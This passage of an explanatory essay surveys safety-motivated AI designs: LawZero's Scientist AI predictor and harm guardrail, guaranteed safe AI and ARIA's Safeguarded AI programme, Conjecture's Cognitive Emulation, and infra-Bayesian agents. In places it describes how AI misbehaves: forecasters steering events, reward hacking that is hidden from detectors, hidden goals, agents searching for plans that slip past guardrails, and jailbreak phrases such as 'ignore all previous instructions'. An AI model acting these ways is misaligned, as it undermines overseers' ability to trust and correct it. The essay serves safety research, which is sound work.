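They also raise an objection to this step. Outside mathematics and formal science, almost all the data would be communication acts, so the system would rarely see confirmed facts of the kind users most want to know. They reply that training would make the system estimate the truth of each claim it reads, even when no record confirms or refutes it. This would give the system plenty of practice, but in fields without measurements it would have little to correct its estimates against.

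There is also no finished method for the conversion. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but leaves the algorithm for later. An automated converter would have to handle an enormous body of text, and a mistake it made consistently would enter the training data as fact. Bengio and colleagues expect errors to be rare and would respond to them with data checks and more cautious answers.

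### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component is a neural network, the Predictor, that takes a statement and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output might be 0.05. The notation $Q(y \mid x)$ stands for the Predictor's probability that statement $y$ is true in context $x$. Training pushes $Q$ towards a target called the Bayesian posterior:

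$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible account of the world before any data, and $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ contextualized records. The prior is meant to be broad and to favour accounts with short descriptions. Updating on the data shifts weight towards the accounts under which the records were likely.

Suppose, for example, that two theories of a drug start out equally plausible, and the records are four times as likely under the first. Their posterior probabilities are then 80 and 20 per cent. If the drug has a 90 per cent chance of helping a new patient under the first theory and a 10 per cent chance under the second, the overall probability that it helps is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The Predictor would report this figure and, unlike a human scientist, would have no drive to run a trial to settle the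 question.

Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest because it depends only on the prior, the data and the range of theories considered, not on the answer's effects. It can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior, because that would require summing over every possible account of the world. The Predictor therefore approximates it with help from a second learned model, the Explainer. For a given question, the Explainer proposes a small set of unobserved statements that might matter, the Predictor estimates how likely each is, and the system averages the answers over several such sets. To judge a mathematical conjecture, for example, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor could then be more confident than it would be from a quick guess, and users could read the sketch.

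Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals, but it otherwise has a good deal of freedom. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover supplies an argument and a weaker, trusted verifier checks it. The Explainer is allowed to produce a misleading argument as long as the Predictor evaluates it neutrally.

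Any route to influence depends partly on whether such a system could compete with a language model. Bengio and colleagues claim that contextualization loses no predictive power. To find out how likely a text is to continue with "rain", one can ask the system for the probability that the true continuation begins with "rain". In principle, such questions recover everything a language model predicts, with the same network design, data and computing power. They have not tested the claim, and it does not cover the skill that frontier models gain later, when they are trained with rewards on long tasks.

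### Keeping consequences out of training

A forecaster can improve its accuracy by influencing the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who is playing for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Any system whose forecasts people act on also has a little influence over outcomes, and training could teach it to use that influence to make its forecasts come true.

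The design addresses this through *consequence invariance*, which means that no part of training may reward or select a Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its answers once people use them. Training compares the Predictor only with a fixed dataset. Developers may record the effects of deployed answers and include them as ordinary observations in the dataset for a later training run. The rule excludes the reward-driven stage of mainstream training. It also excludes subtler kinds of selection, such as saving several versions of a model during training and keeping the one that forecast best once deployed, or the one customers liked most.

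The Predictor would still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers when asked. The system poses such a question as an intervention: if it were to output $q$, how likely would $y$ be? For a forecast that affects its own subject, such as a share price, the system looks for a number that remains right after people have seen it:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

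The symbol $\widetilde{Q}$ stands for the answer the system releases, and "do" means setting that answer from outside. When several numbers satisfy the equation, or none does, the *scaffold* chooses the answer. The scaffold is ordinary program code around the Predictor that people can read and audit. It might choose the answer with the lowest predicted harm. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, ensuring that the system evaluates these hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

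The paper also formally defines consequence invariance. If the possible futures are rearranged in any way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat the original Predictor and its rearranged version exactly alike, so it can't favour the one that leads to some preferred future.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right each turn. Releasing the forecast can shift the probability of a step to the right anywhere between one quarter and three quarters. Left and right are mirror images, so a Predictor that respects the symmetry must push as hard at position −3 as at position 3, but in the opposite direction. It therefore can't steer the marker to 5 from every starting point, which would require pushing right at both positions. It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image.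 The protection depends on the symmetries available, and the paper does not work out how many a realistic world would have.

The exact posterior provably has this property, but a partly trained network will not, because its errors are skewed. The paper therefore requires only that the training process be impartial.

### How the guardrail decides

The Predictor has no preferences about harm, so the scaffold has to supply them. Designers describe a harmful event $H$ in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer, the system asks the Predictor how likely $H$ is if the answer goes out ($p_1$) and how likely it is if the system abstains ($p_0$). It then compares the two in log-odds:

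$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\ \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds the answer.

Suppose the chance of harm is 2 per cent with the answer and 1 per cent without it. The log-odds are about −3.89 and −4.60, so the excess is about 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 would block the answer, but a threshold of 1 would allow it. When harm is rare, the excess depends mainly on the proportional change in its probability, so a one-point rise counts for much more than it does when harm is already an even chance. A rise from 50 to 51 per cent gives an excess of only 0.04, which either threshold would allow.

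In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. LawZero also expects familiar tricks for getting around a chatbot's safety training to work less well on this system. It is not trained to follow instructions, so it would treat the words "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote them. This is plausible, but LawZero says it needs more study.

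LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents checking other companies' agents as a main use, alongside helping scientists generate hypotheses. The calculation assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. But a system steering a car can't abstain harmlessly, so for such cases the paper calls for a separate analysis and a conservative default action.

### What the theorem proves

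The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of how dangerous its answers are, so if the Predictor is flawed, those estimates may be wrong too. Even if the final target of training is honest, training produces many imperfect versions of the network along the way, and developers will have to stop at one of them. The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that such a version is dangerous.

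"Dangerous" has a technical meaning here. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit that the designers set, compared with never answering at all. The honest posterior $P_n$ is the judge of how much the odds rise. At every step of training, the theorem says,

$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor} \ \leq\ C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

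Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, which here measures distance from the honest posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks' weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in any band. As an invented example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any band were dangerous before training, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

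The proof takes only a few lines, since it averages over the bands and applies the two definitions. The result depends entirely on two assumptions, that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar loss and that training does not search for them.

Bengio and colleagues argue that few Predictors would cause serious harm, because doing so would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial turns in each user's conversation as safe, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They call this an illustration and say their theorem does not assume independence.

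But errors in a neural network often share a cause. A Predictor that underrates slow emotional manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 turns because of one flaw. In the extreme case where a single flaw produces every error, the share of dangerous Predictors goes back up to one in a hundred. An appendix to the paper shows where this problem enters the mathematics. It bounds the chance of a dangerous Predictor within a loss band $B$ at training step $t$ by

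$$\exp\left[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B \Psi_B\right]$$

where $d_B$ is roughly the number of questions on which Predictors in the band can differ, and $\Psi_B$ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as that number grows. The other three terms allow for the effects of training, for the way the network starts out, and for the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. With billions of possible questions the last term should swamp the rest, unless $\Psi_B$ is close to zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can vary freely at little cost in loss. A single shared blind spot might be exactly that.

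For the second assumption, they rely on consequence invariance. Training contains no signal about harm in the world, so it does not directly push towards dangerous Predictors. It could still do so by accident if dangerousness correlated with something the training algorithm responds to, such as the size of its corrections. They suggest looking for such correlations in practice, using a stand-in for the dangerous set.

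Experiments could also refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers could train many Predictors, attack those with similar loss, and count how many turn out to be dangerous. A large number would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it. Researchers can't estimate the share of dangerous networks in the low-loss bands, where a finished system would be, just by drawing networks at random, because a network with random weights is practically never accurate.

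A simpler result holds without the second assumption. As a Predictor gets closer to the honest posterior, the deployed system's risk gets closer to the posterior's own. Both results are useful only if the honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail, and checking answers one at a time does not guarantee that. With a threshold of 0.5, ten answers that each add 0.4 would all pass. If their effects added up, they would raise a 1 per cent risk to about 36 per cent. The paper mentions giving the system a total risk budget for all its answers, but leaves the details to later work.

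The mathematics in the paper supports the claim that, if its assumptions hold, the same training target serves both accuracy and safety. LawZero went further when it announced the paper, saying there was "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". In the same announcement, however, it called the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee.

### Objections and gaps

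Safety researchers have long worried that a capable network could develop an internal process with its own goals, even if training never rewarded them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process could do serious harm only by distorting many of the answers the guardrail depends on. The loss penalises those distortions, and the rarity argument is meant to cover the rest. The reply adds no protection beyond these two, and if shared errors make dangerous Predictors common, a hidden goal could be one cause of those errors.

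The problem that Wentworth's Alice worked on, eliciting latent knowledge, also applies here, because a network may hold beliefs that its answers don't reveal. The Explainer helps by stating reasons in sentences, which the Predictor evaluates. A reason that doesn't support the conclusion should show up as an inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues say this is only a partial solution. Beliefs that the network can't express in language would stay hidden.

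Another objection is that useful AI has to search, run experiments and use tools, so a system that only answers questions might lose to one that acts. They propose to have the scaffold handle actions, where people can inspect them, and leave the Predictor unchanged. The Predictor could learn about tools from records of past use. But the guarantee would no longer apply if developers trained the Predictor on its own interactions and rewarded the results.

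This restriction makes the larger ambition harder to achieve, because much of the labs' recent progress has come from that kind of training. LawZero could place its guardrail on an agent trained in the mainstream way, but the agent would keep whatever goals it had learned. LawZero could instead build an agent from the Predictor and a scaffold, but the paper leaves this to future work and does not show that such an agent would be safe.

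Someone also has to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself. They say theirs need not be that good, because it is used only in the guardrail and the analysis, never as a training goal. That seems right for a Predictor answering questions. But an untrusted agent that kept proposing plans until one got past the guardrail would subject both the definition and the Predictor's estimates to the strong optimisation that Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid. The paper's guarantee does not cover adversarial queries.

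The Predictor could estimate whether an action breaks a given moral principle, but it would not supply good values. It would have no goal of upholding the principle, and the paper gives no assurance that it would converge on moral truth.

The theorem defines safety relative to $P_n$. If the data contain too little about some hazard, an honest Predictor will underrate it, and the system will still count as safe under the theorem. The guarantee also doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or a prior or dataset that someone has rigged.

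Deliberate misuse is another gap, because an accurate and obedient source of scientific predictions would be valuable to someone planning an attack. Fornasiere and colleagues say that developers will have to restrict access and governments will have to regulate it. They suggest limiting the public to factual questions and barring questions about how people would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug.

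### What LawZero has, and what it plans to build

The paper contains no experiments. In late November 2026, LawZero's public list of papers, *Research*, included one experimental study. The study tested ordinary language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and found that they could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This may matter for whether a model can notice that it is in training, but the study did not test the Scientist AI design. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was proceeding in steps and evaluating each component at increasing scale. LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI.

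LawZero launched with about US$30 million in funding and a team of over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that it had roughly 40 staff by July 2026 and that its directors hoped for 100 within a year and eventually well over 300.

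The largest change came on 16 September, when LawZero (2026) announced that the governments of Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to BetaKit, the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, through a partnership with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or the labs to pay for training at frontier scale. He told reporters that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If he is right, even the modest version of the project, the guardrail, will eventually need frontier-scale compute.

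LawZero plans to start with the guardrail. Catherine Saine, who runs its operations, told Patriquin that LawZero might work with firms such as the Canadian AI company Cohere to build the method into their systems. "Maybe at the end", she said, there would be a new model that could replace ChatGPT or Claude. So LawZero first wants other companies to adopt its method, and regards displacing them as a possibility. Sam Ramadori, its co-president, said the staff would celebrate even if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's. Whether labs would install and keep such a guardrail depends on their own incentives.

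By November, Bengio expected serious trouble sooner than he had before the Hugging Face attack, he told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LawZero had therefore moved its research towards shorter-term goals. It wanted to show that AI can be trained in a way that does not almost always lead to reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get its reward and tries to hide it.

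He compared today's models to drivers who earn a reward for arriving early on a road with speed detectors. They learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and clever ones might tamper with them. He would like drivers who behave as if someone could always see them. A demonstration of this kind could be much smaller than a full Scientist AI, and would let the labs compare it with their own methods.

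LawZero's system might also fall outside the theorem, whose guarantees assume a Predictor that has learned only from contextualized data. To meet that assumption, LawZero would have to start from random weights and pay for its own pretraining. Starting from an existing language model would be far cheaper, and according to launch reports, LawZero would use open-source models. Bengio and colleagues welcome such experiments as evidence about whether the approach is safer and reasons more accurately. But a model that began that way would already have learned to imitate people, which is one of the two sources of unwanted goals that the design is meant to remove.

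## What do the other safety-motivated alternatives propose?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, makes a broader proposal that counts his own work as one example among several. It argues that developers of sufficiently powerful systems should have to quantify the risk of harm and support the figure with a proof or something close to one. Other outsiders have different concerns. Conjecture, a London company, set out to build AI from reasoning steps that people can read. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of agents, thinks researchers don't yet understand agents well enough to know which designs are promising.

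### A proof built around the AI

Labs mostly judge a model's safety by testing it, but tests can miss failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

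A guaranteed safe system combines an AI with three other parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that, if the world model is right, the AI will meet the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it will.

Suppose, for example, that an AI controls the flow of water into a tank. Each minute it adds $u$ litres, between 0 and 10, and customers draw off $d$ litres. The world model is

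$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u - d, \qquad 2 \leq d \leq 6$$

where $x$ is the amount in the tank. The model gives only a range for $d$ because the engineers have no basis for saying how likely each value is. This is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. The safety specification is that $x$ always stays between 10 litres, below which the pump runs dry, and 100 litres, above which the tank overflows.

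The verifier checks that the tank would stay between 10 and 100 litres even in the worst cases. After the AI acts, the tank can hold at most $x + u - 2$ litres and at least $x + u - 6$, so an action is safe if $16 - x \leq u \leq 102 - x$. With 97 litres in the tank, the AI may add no more than 5, and with 12 litres it must add at least 4. At every level in the safe range, at least one action available to the AI passes this check. A tank that starts in that range will therefore stay there as long as a gatekeeper replaces every action that fails the check with one that passes.

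The proof doesn't include how the AI works. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach doesn't depend on how developers produce the core system, which could be a huge network that nobody can interpret. This makes the approach less clearly an alternative paradigm, since a lab could train its model exactly as before and change only what it lets the model do.

The proof applies to the modelled tank, but the real one might leak. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such errors with a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the real system meets its specification over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For the tank, an error rate of one in a million per minute limits the risk of failure to about 0.14 per cent over a day. Over a year the limit is about 41 per cent, too high to count as a guarantee. An error rate of one in a billion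 per minute would lower the yearly limit to about 0.05 per cent. Engineers have to estimate $\epsilon$ from experience with real tanks and customers, because it can't be derived from the proof.

### From water tanks to people

Engineers already write specifications like this for aircraft controllers, drones and medical devices. Such specifications get harder to write as an AI's work becomes more open-ended. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could require the chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but they would then have to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

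Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked. The lowest-ranked world model, above having none, is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. The paper treats these options as a portfolio, and one system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

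AI could do much of the work. Language models could write world models as programs for experts to audit, and other AI systems could search for the proofs. People are hard to model both readably and accurately, so the paper suggests specifying a set of things a person might do, as in the example of the tank's customers, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The set must include what people really do, but a very wide set can leave the AI with no permitted action. If the tank's customers could draw 120 litres in a minute, no inflow would pass the check.

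The main objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model should produce a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. This is right if the modellers estimate their uncertainty honestly, which is the same problem as finding $\epsilon$.

They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside a network that nobody can read. Also, a plan needs accurate predictions only for the path it follows, while a guarantee has to cover every path the AI might take.

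Their last reply is the most persuasive. Every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine those assumptions. This is a good reason to write them down, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound will be low enough to be useful for a general-purpose agent.

### How ARIA changed its programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded work on guaranteed safe AI through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple, the paper's joint first author. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers that check its actions. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop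 safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) described nine teams across the UK working on methods for such guarantees.

ARIA then revised nearly every part of the plan. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director when he became a technical adviser, set out the new version in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Plan by mid-2026 |
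|---|---|---|
| Tools for modelling and proof | Aimed at controlling physical systems | More money and a wider scope, including software and hardware |
| Machine learning | £18 million to fine-tune models for the work | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Physical systems such as energy and supply chains, in two phases | First-phase projects finish, the second call is dropped, and new funding goes to cybersecurity first |
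| Hoped-for effect | International agreement to use gatekeepers | Infrastructure that is harder to attack |

The first change came in late 2025, just before applications closed for the machine-learning funding. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought the labs would soon produce most of the abilities the programme had planned to fund, and that he would probably have selected no teams. When a colleague raised the idea of stopping, he quickly agreed.

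The labs' progress also undermined the programme's assumptions about how AI would be released. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful models than an open chat interface. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page says that the pace of progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

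This is a larger retreat than the budget suggests, because the programme has moved from restraining powerful AI towards defending the things it might attack. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, so the original plan needed every developer of dangerous AI to use one. Verified infrastructure can withstand an attack by an AI whose developer does not use a gatekeeper. ARIA says its conviction in the vision is unchanged, but the new plan no longer depends on the gatekeeper consensus that was supposed to achieve it.

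Cybersecurity gives the programme a realistic chance of showing results before it ends in late 2027. An earlier American programme, HACMS, produced software with proofs of correctness that held up when expert attackers tried to break it, including on a crewed helicopter. Writing such proofs took so much human labour that the method spread slowly, and Ammann expects AI to remove much of that labour. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A later notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for further products, which another team will attack using AI tools.

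Work on physical systems continues on a smaller scale. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now looking for ways to use the models with industrial partners, so it is some way from having an AI run a supply chain with guarantees.

With these tools, AI systems do the hard work of searching for a proof, and a small, trusted program checks it. People therefore don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to trust the specification, because a correct proof is worthless if the specification is wrong. Ammann recognises this and funds research to help people write and audit specifications. She leaves open whether frontier models will stay steerable enough through 2030 to be useful for the work.

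ARIA will release the tools openly, and Dalrymple hopes the frontier labs will train their models on them. In ARIA's interview, he calls this a win for both parties, because models that are better at proof would make the tools more useful. The labs would get a better check for training by results, since a proof has to cover all cases, while a model can cheat an ordinary software test by handling only the cases in it. Adoption would therefore strengthen the scaling mainstream, and people who object to training by results in principle would gain nothing.

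### Reasoning that people can follow

Conjecture's proposal concerns the AI's internal workings, which a gatekeeper does not change. Connor Leahy, who had co-founded the open research group EleutherAI, started the company with two colleagues in 2022. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023) announced a plan to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. Conjecture thought a system with known limits would be much easier to build than an unlimited one with good aims.

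Conjecture planned to limit its systems by having them copy how people reason. This differs from the brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes prepares for, which would reproduce the brain's way of learning rather than the steps of human thought. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a design that avoids unlimited scaling, autonomous agents, large black boxes, and training a whole system end to end by its results. Bengio shares the objection to this last part of mainstream training, although Conjecture accepts the standard training algorithm as a way for a model to learn about the world.

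To decide whether a company should pay an invoice, a mainstream agent would read the documents and return an answer. In a Cognitive Emulation system, one small model might extract the amount, ordinary code would match it to an order, another model would compare the delivery note, and a written rule would make the decision. Employees could see which step had gone wrong and edit it. A reasoning model also writes out steps, but it may not have reached its answer by following them. With separate modules, the information passed between them should actually determine the result.

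Conjecture would build a library of such modules, use language models sparingly, and keep a person in charge of the system that assembles them. If this worked, developers would know what a system could do before releasing it. The main remaining danger would be misuse by the people who control it.

*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes an interview in which Leahy said he would use a CoEm system to produce "massive amounts of economic value", then offer to trade with everybody on the condition that they did not build AGI. For this to work, the system would have to be worth more to the other developers than the AGI they were giving up. But Conjecture also says its systems would be less powerful than the ones the labs are aiming for, and presents this as the point of the design.

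Critics raised the problem of competition as soon as the proposal appeared. In the online discussion of *Cognitive Emulation*, one commenter argued that building AI this way is harder than building any other kind of AGI, and compared it to the hand-designed systems that preceded deep learning and never worked nearly as well. Another thought Conjecture should have started seven years earlier. A third said that a small group usually contributes parts that others can use, but Cognitive Emulation would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful.

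Defenders answered that nobody knows how to solve alignment, so an idea that is different and not obviously bad deserves a try. One of them cited the human genome, which a competitor using other technology started sequencing about seven years after the public project and finished at about the same time. The comparison shows that a late starter can catch up, but the competitor had a faster sequencing method, and Conjecture would have needed a similar advantage over deep learning. Conjecture withheld most technical details because other developers were racing, so outsiders could not judge whether it had such an advantage.

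There is also a technical doubt, because splitting a system into modules doesn't automatically make it understandable. One point in the same discussion is that builders have to show that each particular design is easier to interpret than the alternative. In the invoice example, each small model could still be a black box, and there could be more readable steps than anyone has time to read, since they could number in the thousands. Writing down how people reason is also hard where they rely on intuition, which Conjecture itself says is part of all human work.

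Little public evidence exists on either question. In February 2024, Leahy (2024) wrote in *Conjecture* that the company had grown from 7 people to 20 and had built language models, among other work. By December 2024, it was using the name "cognitive software" and had published a roadmap. Built In's company profile, *Conjecture*, lists 17 employees and describes the company as offering Cognitive Emulation to large businesses. Conjecture does not appear to have published a test comparing such a system with an ordinary language model for ability or safety.

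Conjecture has not announced that it is giving up on Cognitive Emulation. Its website still presented the idea in August 2026, although the newest article linked there was the 2024 roadmap. If the idea continues at all, it is as a small business product. Leahy, who once planned to buy out his competitors, stopped leading Conjecture in 2026 and now asks governments to stop them. He is US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

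### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy's work begins with a flaw in the standard theory of how an ideal agent should learn. The best guarantees for a Bayesian agent assume that one of its hypotheses is a true and complete description of the world. But a real agent is part of the world it models, along with people and other AI systems at least as complex as itself, so none of its hypotheses can be complete. It may then become very confident in a false hypothesis.

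Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis be a whole set of probability distributions. In simplified form, the agent chooses its policy, the rule by which it acts, as follows:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$$

For each policy $\pi$, the agent finds the distribution $\mu$ in the set $\mathcal{C}$ that gives the lowest expected utility $U$. It then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

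*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot-machine arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every turn. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm because its worst case is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

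A Bayesian agent that treated every value in the ranges as equally likely would also choose the second arm, because its average is 0.6 and the first arm's is 0.5. If the first arm's range were 0.3 to 1, its average would rise to 0.65 and the Bayesian agent would switch to it. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm because it guarantees at least 0.4. It would stay even if the first arm kept paying better, since those payouts might be a trap.

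Such a hypothesis is useful because it can be true without being complete. "The second arm yields a reward of at least 0.4" may hold in a world too complicated for the agent to model. An agent that relies only on statements like this gives up some reward but keeps a guarantee.

The full theory pairs each distribution $\mu$ with a weight $\lambda$ and a constant $b$, and values an outcome function $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. Both matter when the agent learns something. When an observation rules out some possibilities, a Bayesian discards them, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds their value to $b$, so that the policy that looked best before the observation still looks best afterwards. Without these adjustments, an agent that plans for the worst could keep abandoning its plans.

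The theory is also meant for worlds that respond to what an agent is likely to do, as human drivers adapt to a self-driving car. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. In Aryal and colleagues' version, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible dollar. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the dollar, and otherwise nothing. If the agent leaves the dollar with probability $p$, and $\alpha$ is the predictor's accuracy, its expected reward is

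$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha-1) + 1 - \alpha\big] + (1-p)$$

This rises with $p$ whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.55, so the agent should leave the dollar if the predictor is more accurate than that, and it did. The researchers had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

### What caution cost in the first experiment

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first working infra-Bayesian agent of its kind. In their most informative experiment, the agent chooses between two arms, which give a reward 70 and 30 per cent of the time. In a risky world, the better arm also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The agent plans for the worse case without assigning a probability to whether the world is risky.

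When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4 per cent of runs. A Bayesian agent that correctly expected those odds did equally well, but one that believed only 1 per cent of worlds were risky suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs. The infra-Bayesian approach therefore protected the agent from a badly wrong starting belief, but added nothing when the belief was right.

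The infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduced its reward when 99 per cent of worlds were safe. Aryal and colleagues found that its median regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy, was 39.6, against 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian. The better arm yields 0.4 more reward per pull in a safe world, so the cautious agent in effect chose the worse arm 99 times. In exchange, it had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian had them in 1.5 per cent of runs.

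Supporters can reply that the theory doesn't require pessimism about everything. An agent can use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and plan for the worst only where it has none. This agent, for example, used ordinary probabilities for the payouts within each kind of world. But someone has to decide which uncertainties to treat which way, and that decision accounted for nearly all of the loss in the safe worlds.

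All of these are toy problems. The program handles a finite number of outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and single choices whose effects don't carry over to the next turn. It has yet to be extended to larger problems. The theory is further along but still at an early stage. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on how much an agent loses while learning in problems of this sort. It describes the work as having "only scratched the surface" and lists reinforcement learning as a natural next step. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues the theoretical work.

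### Could it compete with language models?

In the 2025 exchange with Demski, the researcher expected any competitive infra-Bayesian system to be little more than a change in fine-tuning. The researcher argued that a language model already learns from its context in a way that resembles ideal induction, so the theory has little to add to pure prediction. The researcher also did not expect openly Bayesian systems, whose workings people can inspect, to match huge opaque networks at predicting text any time soon.

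A general preference for caution would remain, and a lab could add it to the training objective or to the software around a model. Few of the theorems would still apply. Some assume a world without traps, meaning mistakes that can't be undone, and the researcher doubted that such results had anything to do with making a language-model agent safe.

Demski answered with his speculative idea of networks that plan with a learned model of the world. The researcher agreed this was possible in principle but thought it would be very hard for such a system to catch up quickly, and suspected it might be harder to inspect than a language model.

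Kosoy doesn't regard a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI, so she considered it irrelevant whether infra-Bayesianism could improve one. She thinks researchers need to create a theory of agents before they can have much confidence about which approaches are promising. She compared such a theory to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems, and to computational complexity theory, which is useful although its central conjectures remain unproved. Her best guess at a design is called Physicalist Superimitation.

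Kosoy also declined to discuss rough implementations in public because she thought the ideas could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The other researcher said that this left no way to continue the conversation. Her refusal is consistent with that fear, but it also means that nobody outside her circle can check whether a practical version exists.

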